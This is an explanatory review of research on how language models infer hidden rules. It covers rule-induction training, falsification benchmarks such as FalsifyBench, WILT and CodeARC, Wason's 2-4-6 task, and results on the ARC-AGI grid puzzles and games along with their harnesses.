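A loop leaves the model's weights unchanged, but training could make the model better at proposing rules. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction*, tried this on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small 2025 model that reads images and text. Their method, ERIM, teaches the model to write down a rule common to the demonstrations before answering. The demonstrations might show sums with a hidden arithmetic operation.

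The training data came from larger models. One described the images in words, and QwQ-32B then solved the puzzles from those descriptions. The researchers kept a chain of thought only if its answer was right and another model judged its rule to match the intended one. They trained the small model on these chains and on direct answers, then used reinforcement learning.

The next table gives average accuracy on eight sets of puzzles. The second row is a weighted average of the paper's scores for the two benchmarks the sets come from.

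| Training | How the model answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Directly | 49.7% |
| None | After a prompt to state the rule first | 40.3% |
| On direct answers | Directly | 60.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | After reasoning | 68.2% |
| Full ERIM training | After stating a rule | 72.3% |

Before training, asking for a rule lowered the model's score by about nine points, similar to the losses from chain-of-thought prompts in *The Curse of CoT*. After training, the model that stated rules scored 12 points higher than the one trained to answer directly. At least for a small model, whether written reasoning helps with induction depends heavily on whether the model has been trained to do it.

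Reinforcement learning alone produced most of the gain, and the examples of good rules added about four points. The reward checked only the format and the final answer, so a model could earn it with a wrong rule that happened to give the right answer. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that models with more accurate rules also gave more accurate answers. However, the same model judged those rules and filtered the training data, so any bias it had may have affected both the data and the accuracy ratings. They also excluded puzzles that the original model already solved well, which made room for larger gains, and some of the training puzzles resembled the test puzzles.

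Reinforcement learning brought smaller gains on induction in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* and *MMR-Life*. Rewarding any answer that passes a check also risks encouraging answers like the lists of individual trains that some models gave on SLR-Bench.

### What checking cannot decide

Testing a rule on the examples can prove it wrong, but all the rules that pass get the same score. When a model proposes and tests rules in a loop, the choice among those that pass depends largely on which rules the model tends to propose.

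Suppose that, for the list puzzle above, a model proposes "first item" 5 per cent of the time and the patched rule 1 per cent of the time, and that its other proposals all fail. If it keeps drawing rules independently until one fits, the chance of ending with a particular rule h is

q(h) / Q

where q(h) is the probability of proposing h and Q is the total probability of proposing any rule that fits. The model ends with "first item" five times in six and with the patched rule once in six. Allowing 15 draws instead of five raises the chance of finding a rule that fits from 27 to 60 per cent, but the odds between the two rules stay at five to one. Feedback can change those odds, and for a model that likes to patch its rules it may change them for the worse.

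Proposing more rules per round can lower accuracy. On MiniSCAN, GPT-4 got 98.2 per cent of new outputs right with one proposal per round and 93.3 per cent with five. Qiu and colleagues suggest that choosing the best of five by its score on the examples may favour rules that fit those examples too closely.

Wrong examples also make checking less reliable, because they can make the true rule fail and let a rule patched to fit them pass. When Qiu and colleagues changed one or two numbers in the output of one example in eight on List Functions, GPT-4 did substantially worse. Telling it that some examples might be wrong recovered only part of the loss. People's scores also fell, but by less.

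Even perfect examples can leave the rule open. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with two demonstrations from Hero's Journey. A guardian who is a ranger and a prophet falls to a large red weapon, and one who is a captain and a chirurgeon falls to a short purple weapon. At least four rules fit both, and they disagree about a ranger who is a chirurgeon:

| Rule | Weapon for a ranger who is a chirurgeon |
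|---|---|
| Class sets the size, role sets the colour | Large purple |
| Role sets the size, class sets the colour | Short red |
| Class sets both | Large red |
| Role sets both | Short purple |

An interpreter would give all four rules a perfect score, however many rounds the loop ran. One demonstration with this guardian would rule out three of them, but a model with a fixed set of demonstrations cannot obtain it.

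## Rule discovery when the model chooses its own examples

A model that could choose its own examples could settle that case by asking which weapon defeats a ranger who is a chirurgeon, but it would first have to come up with that question. In 1960 a psychologist showed that people often fail to ask such questions, and since 2024 several groups have given versions of his task to language models. Reasoning models have mostly done better than ordinary ones. Their lead could come from inferring the rule better, from choosing more useful examples, or from judging better when they have enough evidence to guess.

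### Three numbers and a hidden rule

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. Students wrote down as many other triples as they liked, with a reason for choosing each one, and Wason said whether it fitted. He told them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. After a wrong announcement they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

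The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right at their first announcement, 22 first announced a wrong rule, and one never announced a rule. One of the 22 tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four fitted the rule, so she announced that each number was two more than the last. Her next three announcements all described equal steps in different words. After that she tried 1, 4, 9, which led her to the rule.

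The six successful students tried an average of 8.0 triples before announcing a rule, and the 22 tried 3.7. Wason also calculated the ratio of triples that conflicted with the reasons a student had written down to triples that agreed with them. It averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22. Psychologists call the habit of looking for evidence that supports one's own idea confirmation bias.

### Positive and negative tests

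Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, worked out when relying on positive tests does harm. A positive test tries an example that should fit the rule if the current hypothesis is correct, while a negative test tries one that should not. Relying on positive tests does harm, for example, when the hypothesis is "even numbers rising by two" and the true rule is "any rising numbers".

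| Triple | Kind of test | Answer | Effect on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Positive | Yes | Survives |
| 6, 4, 2 | Negative | No | Survives |
| 3, 5, 7 | Negative | Yes | Refuted |

If the solver's hypothesis is "even numbers that rise by two" and the true rule is "rising numbers", every triple that fits the hypothesis also fits the true rule, so every positive test gets a yes. Only a negative test, meaning a triple that doesn't fit the hypothesis, can refute it, and only if that triple fits the true rule. The triple 6, 4, 2 can't refute the hypothesis because it fits neither rule.

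With a different true rule, the same hypothesis may need a different kind of test.

| True rule | The hypothesis is | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rising numbers | Too narrow | None | 3, 5, 7 (yes) |
| Even numbers rising by two, none above 10 | Too broad | 20, 22, 24 (no) | None |
| Any three numbers below 10 | Partly overlapping | 20, 22, 24 (no) | 5, 1, 3 (yes) |

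Klayman and Ha therefore regard positive testing as a good general strategy rather than a bias. It fails in Wason's task because Wason deliberately chose a rule much broader than the ones people think of when they see 2, 4, 6.

### Word categories instead of numbers

Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, built games in which a model's first hypothesis is likely to be too narrow. They avoided number rules because language models have probably read about Wason's task. The hidden rules are word categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. In one game the rule is "animal", but the three starting items (pocketed bat, skimmer and tarsius glis) all belong to the narrower category "vertebrate".

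On each turn, the model either guesses the rule or names three new items and its current hypothesis. A referee then says whether all three items fit the rule. A wrong guess has no penalty beyond the lost turn, and the game ends after 20 turns.

Twelve models from 2025 and 2026 played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B won 68 per cent, while the best non-reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41 per cent. Reasoning training was not enough by itself, since two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano (12 per cent) and Qwen3.5-9B (21 per cent), did worse than every non-reasoning model. Results also varied widely by category. GPT-5.2-Chat won every game about animals, but most models won no more than 30 per cent of the games about man-made objects, whose subcategories have little in common.

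Models that tried to confirm their hypotheses more often tended to succeed less often. The ordinary models used between 66 and 82 per cent of their tests to try to confirm a hypothesis, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.2-Chat and 24 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between this share and the success rate was −0.78, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other.

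Bertolazzi and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 1,200 games:

log-odds of winning = 1.96 − 4.15c − 0.12r + u

Here c is the share of confirming tests in the game, r is 1 if a human check found a mistake by the referee and 0 if not, and u is an adjustment for each model. If u is average and the check found no mistake, the predicted chance of winning is 75 per cent when a fifth of the tests are confirming and 20 per cent when four fifths are.

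This does not prove that confirming tests cause losses. The regression does not control for category, and artifacts had both the lowest success rates and the highest shares of confirming tests. A model that can't think of a broader category will probably fail and may also keep testing the narrow one. Still, the same pattern appears within single models. About 20 per cent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were confirming in games it won, compared with 50 per cent in games it lost.

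### Models as their own referees

Each model also refereed its own games, through separate calls without access to the rest of the game. A model with poor knowledge of categories could therefore give itself wrong verdicts. To check for this, a human annotator used WordNet to judge one randomly chosen test and one guess from each game. Most models' verdicts were right 85 to 95 per cent of the time. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.34 for Mistral-Small-24B's verdicts on guesses to 0.98 for GPT-5.2-Chat.

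In the regression, a detected mistake had no clear effect on winning, but the check could easily have missed an effect because it covered only one test per game. If a referee gets one verdict in ten wrong, a game with ten tests has a 65 per cent chance of containing at least one wrong verdict, but checking one test detects a mistake only 10 per cent of the time. Many games counted as free of mistakes must therefore have contained some, which would make any harm look smaller. The most successful player also had the most accurate referee. Using the same referee for every model would have removed this advantage.

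The referee also labelled each test as meant to confirm or to refute the hypothesis, and the human check did not cover those labels. At least one looks wrong. GPT-5.2-Chat tested "chair, car, computer" under the hypothesis that the words contain the letter "o", and the referee labelled this a negative test. On its next turn, the model wrote that all three words contain an "o", so the test was probably meant to confirm the hypothesis.

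### Losing a game despite good tests

The models stated a hypothesis with every test, so Bertolazzi and colleagues could compare each hypothesis with the true rule. They had GPT-5-Mini label each one as too narrow, too broad, partly overlapping, completely separate or correct. For almost all the models, more than half of the hypotheses were too narrow, which is the error the task was designed to produce.

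They then counted how often a test refuted the hypothesis. The rate was 59 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, 53 for GPT-OSS-120B and 50 for GPT-5.2-Chat, but only 27 for GPT-5-Nano and 18 for Llama-4-Maverick, an ordinary model. The rate correlated at −0.94 with the share of confirming tests. A strong correlation is expected, since testing an example that fits the hypothesis can never refute a hypothesis that is too narrow. A refutation helps only if the model then thinks of a better rule, and GPT-OSS-20B, which refuted its hypotheses most often, won fewer games than GPT-OSS-120B or GPT-5.2-Chat.

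In lost games, models more often had hypotheses that partly overlapped with the true rule. For GPT-5.2-Chat, the share of turns with such a hypothesis was 27 percentage points higher in lost games than in won ones. Models also turned to the spelling or sound of the words, for example by suggesting that all the items start with the same letter. GPT-5.2-Chat did this at least once in 92 per cent of its lost games. This may be a sign of failure rather than its cause. A lost game lasts 20 turns, while GPT-5.2-Chat's won games lasted fewer than six on average, so it had many more turns in lost games to run out of sensible ideas.

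A model can choose good tests and still fail to infer the rule, as one lost game shows. The rule was "artifact", and GPT-5.2-Chat started from a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. The referee labelled nine of its 14 tests negative. By turn 12, the referee had accepted gears, springs and pulleys, as well as a chair, a car and a computer, and had rejected a rock, a tree and a river. "Man-made object" explained all of these answers, but the model guessed "contains the letter 'o'", although "relay", "chair" and "car" have no "o". It later guessed "countable nouns", although the referee had already rejected "cat, dog, bird". The model failed to check its guesses against the earlier answers, a step that a chain of thought should make easier.

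### The same models with thinking on and off

FalsifyBench compares different models, so it cannot show what reasoning adds to any one of them. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with thinking on and off, using number rules such as "all odd" or "the middle number is the largest". Each of the 80 games starts with three numbers that fit four rules, including the true one. On each of 45 turns, the model states its best guess at the rule, proposes three numbers and learns whether they fit the true rule. A game counts as a success if any of the guesses is right, so the model never has to decide when to stop.

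The table gives the results for Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 models. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's ratios, show the share of tests that contradicted the model's own hypothesis.

| Model | Rule found, off | Rule found, on | Contradicting tests, off | Contradicting tests, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 26% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 42% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 33% | 12% |

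With thinking off, the models wrote only seven or eight tokens per turn, so they were answering directly. Thinking raised success in all three models, though with 80 games the gain for the largest could be due to chance. The share of contradicting tests fell by half or more, so better use of such tests can't explain the gain. Thinking most likely helped the models form better hypotheses or check them against earlier answers.

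The drop in contradicting tests may not be a sign of stronger bias. Jhaveri and colleagues ran each hypothesis as a program to check whether the proposed numbers fitted it, whereas FalsifyBench tries to measure what the model intended. A model that answers without thinking may contradict its hypothesis by accident, for example by miscalculating a sum, though such a test can still be informative.

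Thinking did not always help in a second task, the Blicket test, which psychologists designed for children. The model puts objects on a machine to find out which ones turn it on, and whether it takes one of them or all of them. Over 192 games, thinking raised success from 11 to 32 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 25 to 50 for Qwen3-14B, but Qwen3-32B's success fell from 64 to 57. The ordinary Llama 3.3 70B solved 78 per cent, while the version that DeepSeek trained to reason solved 41. The two models that did worse with reasoning also ran fewer tests that contradicted their hypotheses. One explanation is that reasoning improved their inference but made their tests less varied, and that the loss of variety had the larger effect in this task.

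### Prompts that change the tests

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to change how models choose their tests, using two methods that psychologists had developed for people. For "think in opposites", they told the model to pick a property of its last three numbers and propose three numbers with the opposite property. After 2, 4, 6, for example, a model might try decreasing numbers. For "dual goal", they told the model to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for all other triples, called MED. According to Klayman and Ha, this helps people because they keep making positive tests but now make them for both rules, and a positive test of the MED rule is a negative test of the DAX rule.

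The paper's main result, that the share of rules found rose from 42 to 56 per cent, covers only the six models with thinking turned on. The averages below come from the paper's scores for each model.

| Models | Ordinary prompt | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with thinking on | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five with thinking off | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The prompts changed the tests while the models stayed the same, so this is better evidence that the choice of tests matters than a correlation would be. It also suggests that a model needs some written reasoning to follow such advice, especially the dual-goal version, which requires tracking two rules. Part of the gain may have another source, because QwQ-32B improved from 50 to 59 per cent when prompted to think in opposites, although the balance of its tests hardly changed.

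A model can also learn the habit through training. After training on its own tests from the think-in-opposites games, Qwen3-8B did better at both the number game and the Blicket test without the special prompt. It also became better at correcting its mistakes in mathematics. With up to five retries on problems from a 2025 competition, it solved 60 per cent, up from 33 per cent before training.

### Giving one model another's tests

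*WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) separates inference from the choice of tests more directly. The benchmark has 50 hidden rules about three numbers, such as "x + y = z". The model gets no starting example, can test up to 30 triples and then has one chance to state the rule as a Python function.

| Model | Rules found, out of 50 | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 16.4 |
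| o1-mini (reasoning) | 13 | 12.1 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 12 | 8.1 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 11 | 14.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 11 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 9 | 15.3 |

The differences between the top-scoring models are too small to mean much, but the early reasoning models stopped testing sooner than most. To find out whether this lowered their scores, Banatt and colleagues gave each model the tests and answers that another model had collected, without that model's reasoning, and asked for the rule. With ChatGPT-4o's tests, o1-mini found 19 rules, six more than it had found with its own tests in the full game. So o1-mini was better at inferring rules than its original score suggested, but it had collected weaker evidence. The 19 rules were the best result from many pairings, so luck probably contributed.

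o1-preview's attempt at the rule x ≥ y ≥ z is a clear example. It tried 1, 1, 1 and learned that three equal numbers fit. It then tried four more triples of equal numbers, which all fitted, and two triples that rise, which did not. It guessed "all three are equal" with 21 tests left. Testing 3, 2, 1 would have refuted that guess. The two rising triples were negative tests as well, but they lay outside the true rule, like 6, 4, 2 in Wason's task.

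### Hidden programs with a counterexample finder

*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models, released between late 2023 and early 2025, on the harder task of reproducing 1,114 hidden Python functions. A model starts with ten input-output pairs and can request the outputs for inputs it chooses, up to a total of 30 pairs. It can submit a program twice. Checking software then looks for an input on which the program and the hidden function differ, and gives the model any it finds.

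| Model | Functions reproduced | Pairs seen, on average |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 52.7% | 16.0 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 47.7% | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 41.3% | 20.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.8% | 24.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.5% | 25.1 |
| GPT-4o | 28.7% | 25.2 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 15.4% | 25.7 |

(These scores are for functions without informative names. With the original names, every model did better.)

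Three of the four reasoning models performed best, and they needed fewer examples than the rest. The fourth, QwQ-32B, is an unexplained exception. It was the best open-weight model in Jhaveri and colleagues' number game, so the cause may be how it handled this benchmark's format rather than poor inference.

Most of o3-mini's success did not depend on inputs it chose itself. Across the versions with and without names, it averaged 51.3 per cent with a limit of ten pairs, which apparently leaves no room for queries beyond the starting examples, and 56.1 per cent with a limit of 30. Counterexamples seem to have mattered more. o3-mini's first program passed the checking software in 38.9 per cent of cases, so the chance to revise it added about 17 points. Another 28.7 per cent of its first programs reproduced all ten starting examples but were still wrong, as one would expect when more than one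 rule fits the examples. In those cases, the checking software, rather than the model, found the inputs that showed the program was wrong.

This makes *CodeARC* mainly a test of inference and revision, and reasoning models did well at both. Together with the swapped tests in *WILT* and the thinking switch in the number game, this result suggests that reasoning models lead more because they infer rules better than because they choose better tests. The strongest evidence that they choose better tests comes from FalsifyBench, where the successful reasoning models tried to refute their hypotheses far more often than ordinary models did. Those reasoning models are much newer than the ones in *WILT* and *CodeARC*, so developers may have trained them to test more widely.

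### Deciding when to guess

The penalty for a wrong guess differs between these experiments. In *WILT*, a wrong guess ends the attempt, which made o1-preview's early stop so damaging. In FalsifyBench, it uses up one turn and reveals that the hypothesis is wrong. Llama-4-Maverick averaged almost seven guesses per game, using the referee's answers in place of informative tests. Kimi-K2.5 averaged 0.89, so it must have finished at least 11 of its 100 games without guessing. Some of the stronger models reached the right rule but then dropped it or ran out of turns before guessing.

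Louapre measured this decision directly with the card game Eleusis, in which a hidden rule, such as "only red cards" or "alternate odd and even ranks", determines which cards are accepted. On each of up to 30 turns, the model plays one of the 12 cards in its hand, states its best rule and its confidence, and chooses whether to make a formal guess. It loses one point for each turn it waits and two for each wrong guess. If its current rule has probability p of being right, guessing now is worthwhile when p > 2(1 − p), or when p is above two thirds.

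The current results, which Hugging Face publishes on the study's web page, cover 15 models on 26 rules, with three deals of the cards for each rule. GPT-5.2 Pro eventually solved 97 per cent of its rounds, more than any other model, but came fifth on points. On average, it had the right rule for 4.6 turns before guessing it. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average scores, 17.3 and 17.0.

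Most of the other models made too many wrong guesses. When models reported 80 per cent confidence, they were often right only about 20 per cent of the time. They partly made up for this by waiting to guess until their reported confidence was above two thirds, which would be too cautious for a model whose confidence matched how often it was right. GPT-5.2 Pro's confidence was the most accurate, so it had the least reason to wait.

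Louapre ran Gemini 3 Flash at two levels of reasoning effort, though the study has no comparison with thinking turned off. High effort raised the model's average score by about one point, to 14.0. A second scoring method removes the penalty for wrong guesses and gives a model credit as soon as it states the right rule, even without a formal guess. The gap between the two scores was smaller at low effort, so high effort raised the second score more. If the difference is not just noise from 78 rounds, extra reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash better at finding rules, but the model lost part of the benefit by guessing at the wrong time. Louapre did not examine whether models chose cards to confirm or to refute their rules.

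## The ARC-AGI grid puzzles and games

ARC-AGI, the best-known test of rule inference in AI, uses coloured grids. Its rules are often easy to see but hard to put into words, whereas the rules in the card and number games usually fit in a sentence. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, now runs a series of three tests. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a solver gets a fixed set of examples. In ARC-AGI-3, it plays a game and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The best systems now score above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and, with suitable software around the model, close to 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, but long chains of thought are only one of the reasons for these scores.

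### What a puzzle looks like

Most puzzles show two to five pairs of input and output grids, then a new input grid. The solver must get every cell of the new output right and usually has two attempts. Real grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, but a small invented puzzle works the same way. The digits stand for colours, and 0 is the background.

```
Demonstration 1         Demonstration 2         New input

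5 5 0 0     5 5 0 0     0 1 0 0     0 0 0 0     3 3 0 0
5 0 0 2  →  5 0 0 0     0 0 0 8  →  0 0 0 8     3 3 0 7
0 0 0 2     0 0 0 0     0 0 8 8     0 0 8 8     0 0 0 0
```

Most people would infer that the larger shape stays and the smaller one disappears, so the answer keeps the block of 3s. The rule "keep the shape with the higher digit" also fits both demonstrations, but it would keep the 7. Someone looking at coloured squares would hardly think of that rule, but it is a natural guess for a language model, which usually receives the grid as digits.

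### o3's jump in December 2024

For years, developers improved language models mainly by training larger networks on more text, but this barely helped with ARC-AGI-1. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. The ordinary models that Zheng and colleagues tested solved fewer of these puzzles with short chains of thought than without them.

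In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on 100 puzzles that it had not published.

| Setting | Score | Chains of thought per puzzle | Tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute | 75.7% | 6 | 33 million |
| Higher compute | 87.5% | 1,024 | 5.7 billion |

Both rows work out to about 55,000 tokens per chain, so OpenAI spent the extra computation on more chains rather than longer ones. Using 172 times as much computation added 12 points to the score.

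Besides adding reasoning, OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison. The public release of o3, which ARC Prize tested in April 2025, scored much lower. OpenAI said it had not trained this model directly on ARC puzzles, but the release also used less computation than the preview, and OpenAI had tuned it for use in products. The drop therefore does not show how much training on the puzzles had helped the preview.

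The April tests are more useful for comparing levels of reasoning within one model.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1, low effort | ARC-AGI-1, medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41% | 53% |
| o4-mini | 21% | 41% |

More reasoning clearly helped both models on the first test. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were much too hard for them. Both scored below 3 per cent at either reasoning level, so more reasoning made little difference.

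At high effort, the models often failed to return an answer. On ARC-AGI-1, o4-mini answered only 29 of 100 puzzles and got 89 per cent of those right. It had probably finished the easier ones, so 89 per cent is far too high an estimate of its accuracy on all 100. Counting every missing answer as wrong would give about 26 per cent, well below its score at medium effort. The score therefore depends heavily on how unfinished chains of thought are counted, and ARC Prize advises against treating these runs as results.

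### From 24 to 91 per cent on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format of the first test but has harder puzzles, many of which combine several rules. People can solve all of them without training, according to the human study in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). AI systems solved far fewer. NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won the 2025 competition with a score of 24.03 per cent, using a fine-tuned model of 4 billion parameters.

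ARC Prize released its 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent, the foundation's target for its grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25 per cent. That is equivalent to solving 109.5 of the 120 puzzles in the private set (a puzzle with two new inputs can earn half a point).

The score came from puzzles that the competitors could not see. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the system ran offline, so it could not have called GPT-6 Astra or any other commercial model over the internet. The notes to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* put the computing budget for competition entries at $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The score therefore reflects the performance of a cheap system built for these puzzles, not the reasoning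 of a general chatbot.

Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning, in which a system works with explicit rules or programs, and test-time adaptation, in which it adjusts itself to each puzzle while solving it. Both approaches have a longer history on ARC, and neither requires a model to write out its reasoning.

### Training on the puzzle itself

Unlike in-context learning, test-time training changes the network's weights for each puzzle. For a puzzle with three demonstrations, a typical procedure is:

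1. Hide the output of one demonstration and treat it as the question, with the other two as examples. Doing this for each demonstration in turn gives three practice puzzles.
2. Rotate and mirror the grids. With eight orientations, three practice puzzles become 24, and swapping colours produces many more.
3. Train the network on these practice puzzles for a short time.
4. Have the network predict the output for the real new input.
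5. Restore the original weights before the next puzzle.

This is a form of transduction, because the network never states a rule. Rotating the grids and swapping colours also builds in the useful prior knowledge that most rules do not depend on direction or on particular colours. A network trained this way would be less likely to learn "keep the higher digit" in the invented puzzle, because after some colour swaps the larger shape has the lower digit.

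According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2024*, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent during the 2024 competition, and test-time training was one of the main causes. The report adds that no system that predicted grids directly without test-time training had scored above 11 per cent.

The method does not need a language model. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trains a small network from random weights for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It learns from the public training puzzles and from the demonstrations of the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Each puzzle has its own learned label, a list of numbers that sets which rule the network applies. The network solved 44 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. The April 2025 release of o4-mini, at medium effort, solved about the same share of the hidden ones. On ARC-AGI-2,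 Vakde's network solved only 7 per cent. By late 2026, another network trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, had reached 35.69 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

A network with no chain of thought can thus infer a good share of these rules by learning directly from the examples, but nobody can read off the rules it finds.

### Searching for a program

Program search instead looks for an explicit program that turns every demonstration input into its output, then runs that program on the new input. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a program-search system they built without a neural network. It changes candidate programs step by step and favours those that describe the examples most compactly, which gives it an explicit bias towards simple rules. AlexNot solved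 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33 per cent), using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time for each.

Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC's 2025 network. The combination scored 31.53 per cent on the competition leaderboard, more than either system scored alone, so the two must solve partly different puzzles.

Li, Hu and colleagues found the same division in 2024 with their matched networks. On 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the networks that wrote programs solved about 38 per cent, and those that predicted the grid directly solved about 43 per cent. A combined system first looked for a program that reproduced all the demonstrations, and predicted the grid directly only if it found none. It solved about 57 per cent, close to the average person's 60 per cent.

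That order makes sense because the system can test a program on the demonstrations and discard it if it gets one wrong, but it cannot check a predicted grid this way. However, both rules for the invented puzzle would pass that test.

### Loops around reasoning models

Reasoning models can also write and revise programs. ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop" because many of the best systems proposed a solution, tested it and improved it, a process similar to Qiu and colleagues' hypothesis refinement.

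The company Poetiq built one of these loops around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. By ARC Prize's measurements, the model alone solved 31 per cent of hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 81 cents per puzzle. With the loop, it solved 54 per cent. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) puts the loop's cost at $30.57 per puzzle, compared with $77.16 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's system for long reasoning, which scored 45 per cent. The loop therefore used its computation better than Deep Think, but it cost almost 38 times as much as the model alone, so part of the 23-point gain must come from more reasoning.

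Familiarity with the puzzles is harder to rule out. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to digits by the colours that ARC uses, although the prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC. Its training data evidently included ARC material, though not necessarily the hidden puzzles, which follow different rules. But a model that has learned what kinds of rule the designers like can make better initial guesses, so some of what looks like better reasoning may come from familiarity with the test. *ARC Prize 2025* calls this knowledge-dependent overfitting.

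### Right grids and unintended rules

Beger and colleagues tested models on ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles in the same format as ARC-AGI, and found that o3 could produce a correct grid using an unintended rule.

When the models received pictures instead of text, they got far fewer grids right, but many of their stated rules captured the intended idea, which they then failed to apply. Accuracy therefore understated the models' understanding with pictures, whereas it had overstated it with text. Running the stated rule as code could help when the models have the right rule but misapply it. If the rule is wrong, code would only apply the wrong rule more exactly.

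ARC-AGI-2 scores do not show how often the newest systems use shortcuts. Most puzzles have only one or two new inputs, so a rule that works on those earns full marks even if it would fail on others. Mondorf and colleagues tested ten new inputs per puzzle, which makes such rules much easier to detect. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of the 2026 competition winners, although their code is open.

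### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, removes the demonstrations. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions. It gets no list of objects, no rules and no goal. After each action, it receives the new grid.

If pressing "up" moves a small blue square, the player might infer that it controls the square. It might then discover that grey cells block the square and that touching a yellow cell changes the square's shape. The player has good evidence of what counts as winning only after finishing the first level. Wason's students also had to choose their own tests, but they knew from the start that they were looking for a rule about three numbers.

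The score compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. To score 100 per cent, a player must complete every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. People can finish all the games, but OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public ones. A player that eventually works out every rule can still score badly if it takes too many actions to do so, and the models are not told that their actions count against them.

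The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on hidden games and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard comparison with 81.2 per cent.

### What happens when a model forgets its reasoning

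Part of the early failure came from the harness, the software that feeds a model observations, stores its memory and passes on its actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two problems with the official harness that ARC Prize used for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The record kept its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and hypotheses behind them, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so at most 42 grids fit, and the model could lose the observation from which it had inferred a rule.

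OpenAI changed the setup to use retained reasoning, which keeps the model's earlier chains of thought in the record, and compaction, which replaces old material with a summary when the record gets too long. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote one-sixth as many tokens.

In this case, a higher score went with much less reasoning. In a one-shot puzzle, the model needs its chain of thought only until it answers, but in a game the chain of thought also stores what the model has inferred so far. If the model remembers the hypothesis "grey cells block me", it can test it with the next move. Otherwise, it must infer the rule again and may come up with a different one each time.

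The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from retained reasoning, because OpenAI published no score with only one of the settings on. OpenAI reports that the model thought less before each action and followed more coherent strategies once its earlier reasoning was retained, and that compaction then raised the score further. Both changes seem to have helped, but separating their effects would require runs with neither setting, with each one alone and with both. The effects may not simply add up, because retained reasoning takes up space and, without compaction, could push old observations out of the record sooner.

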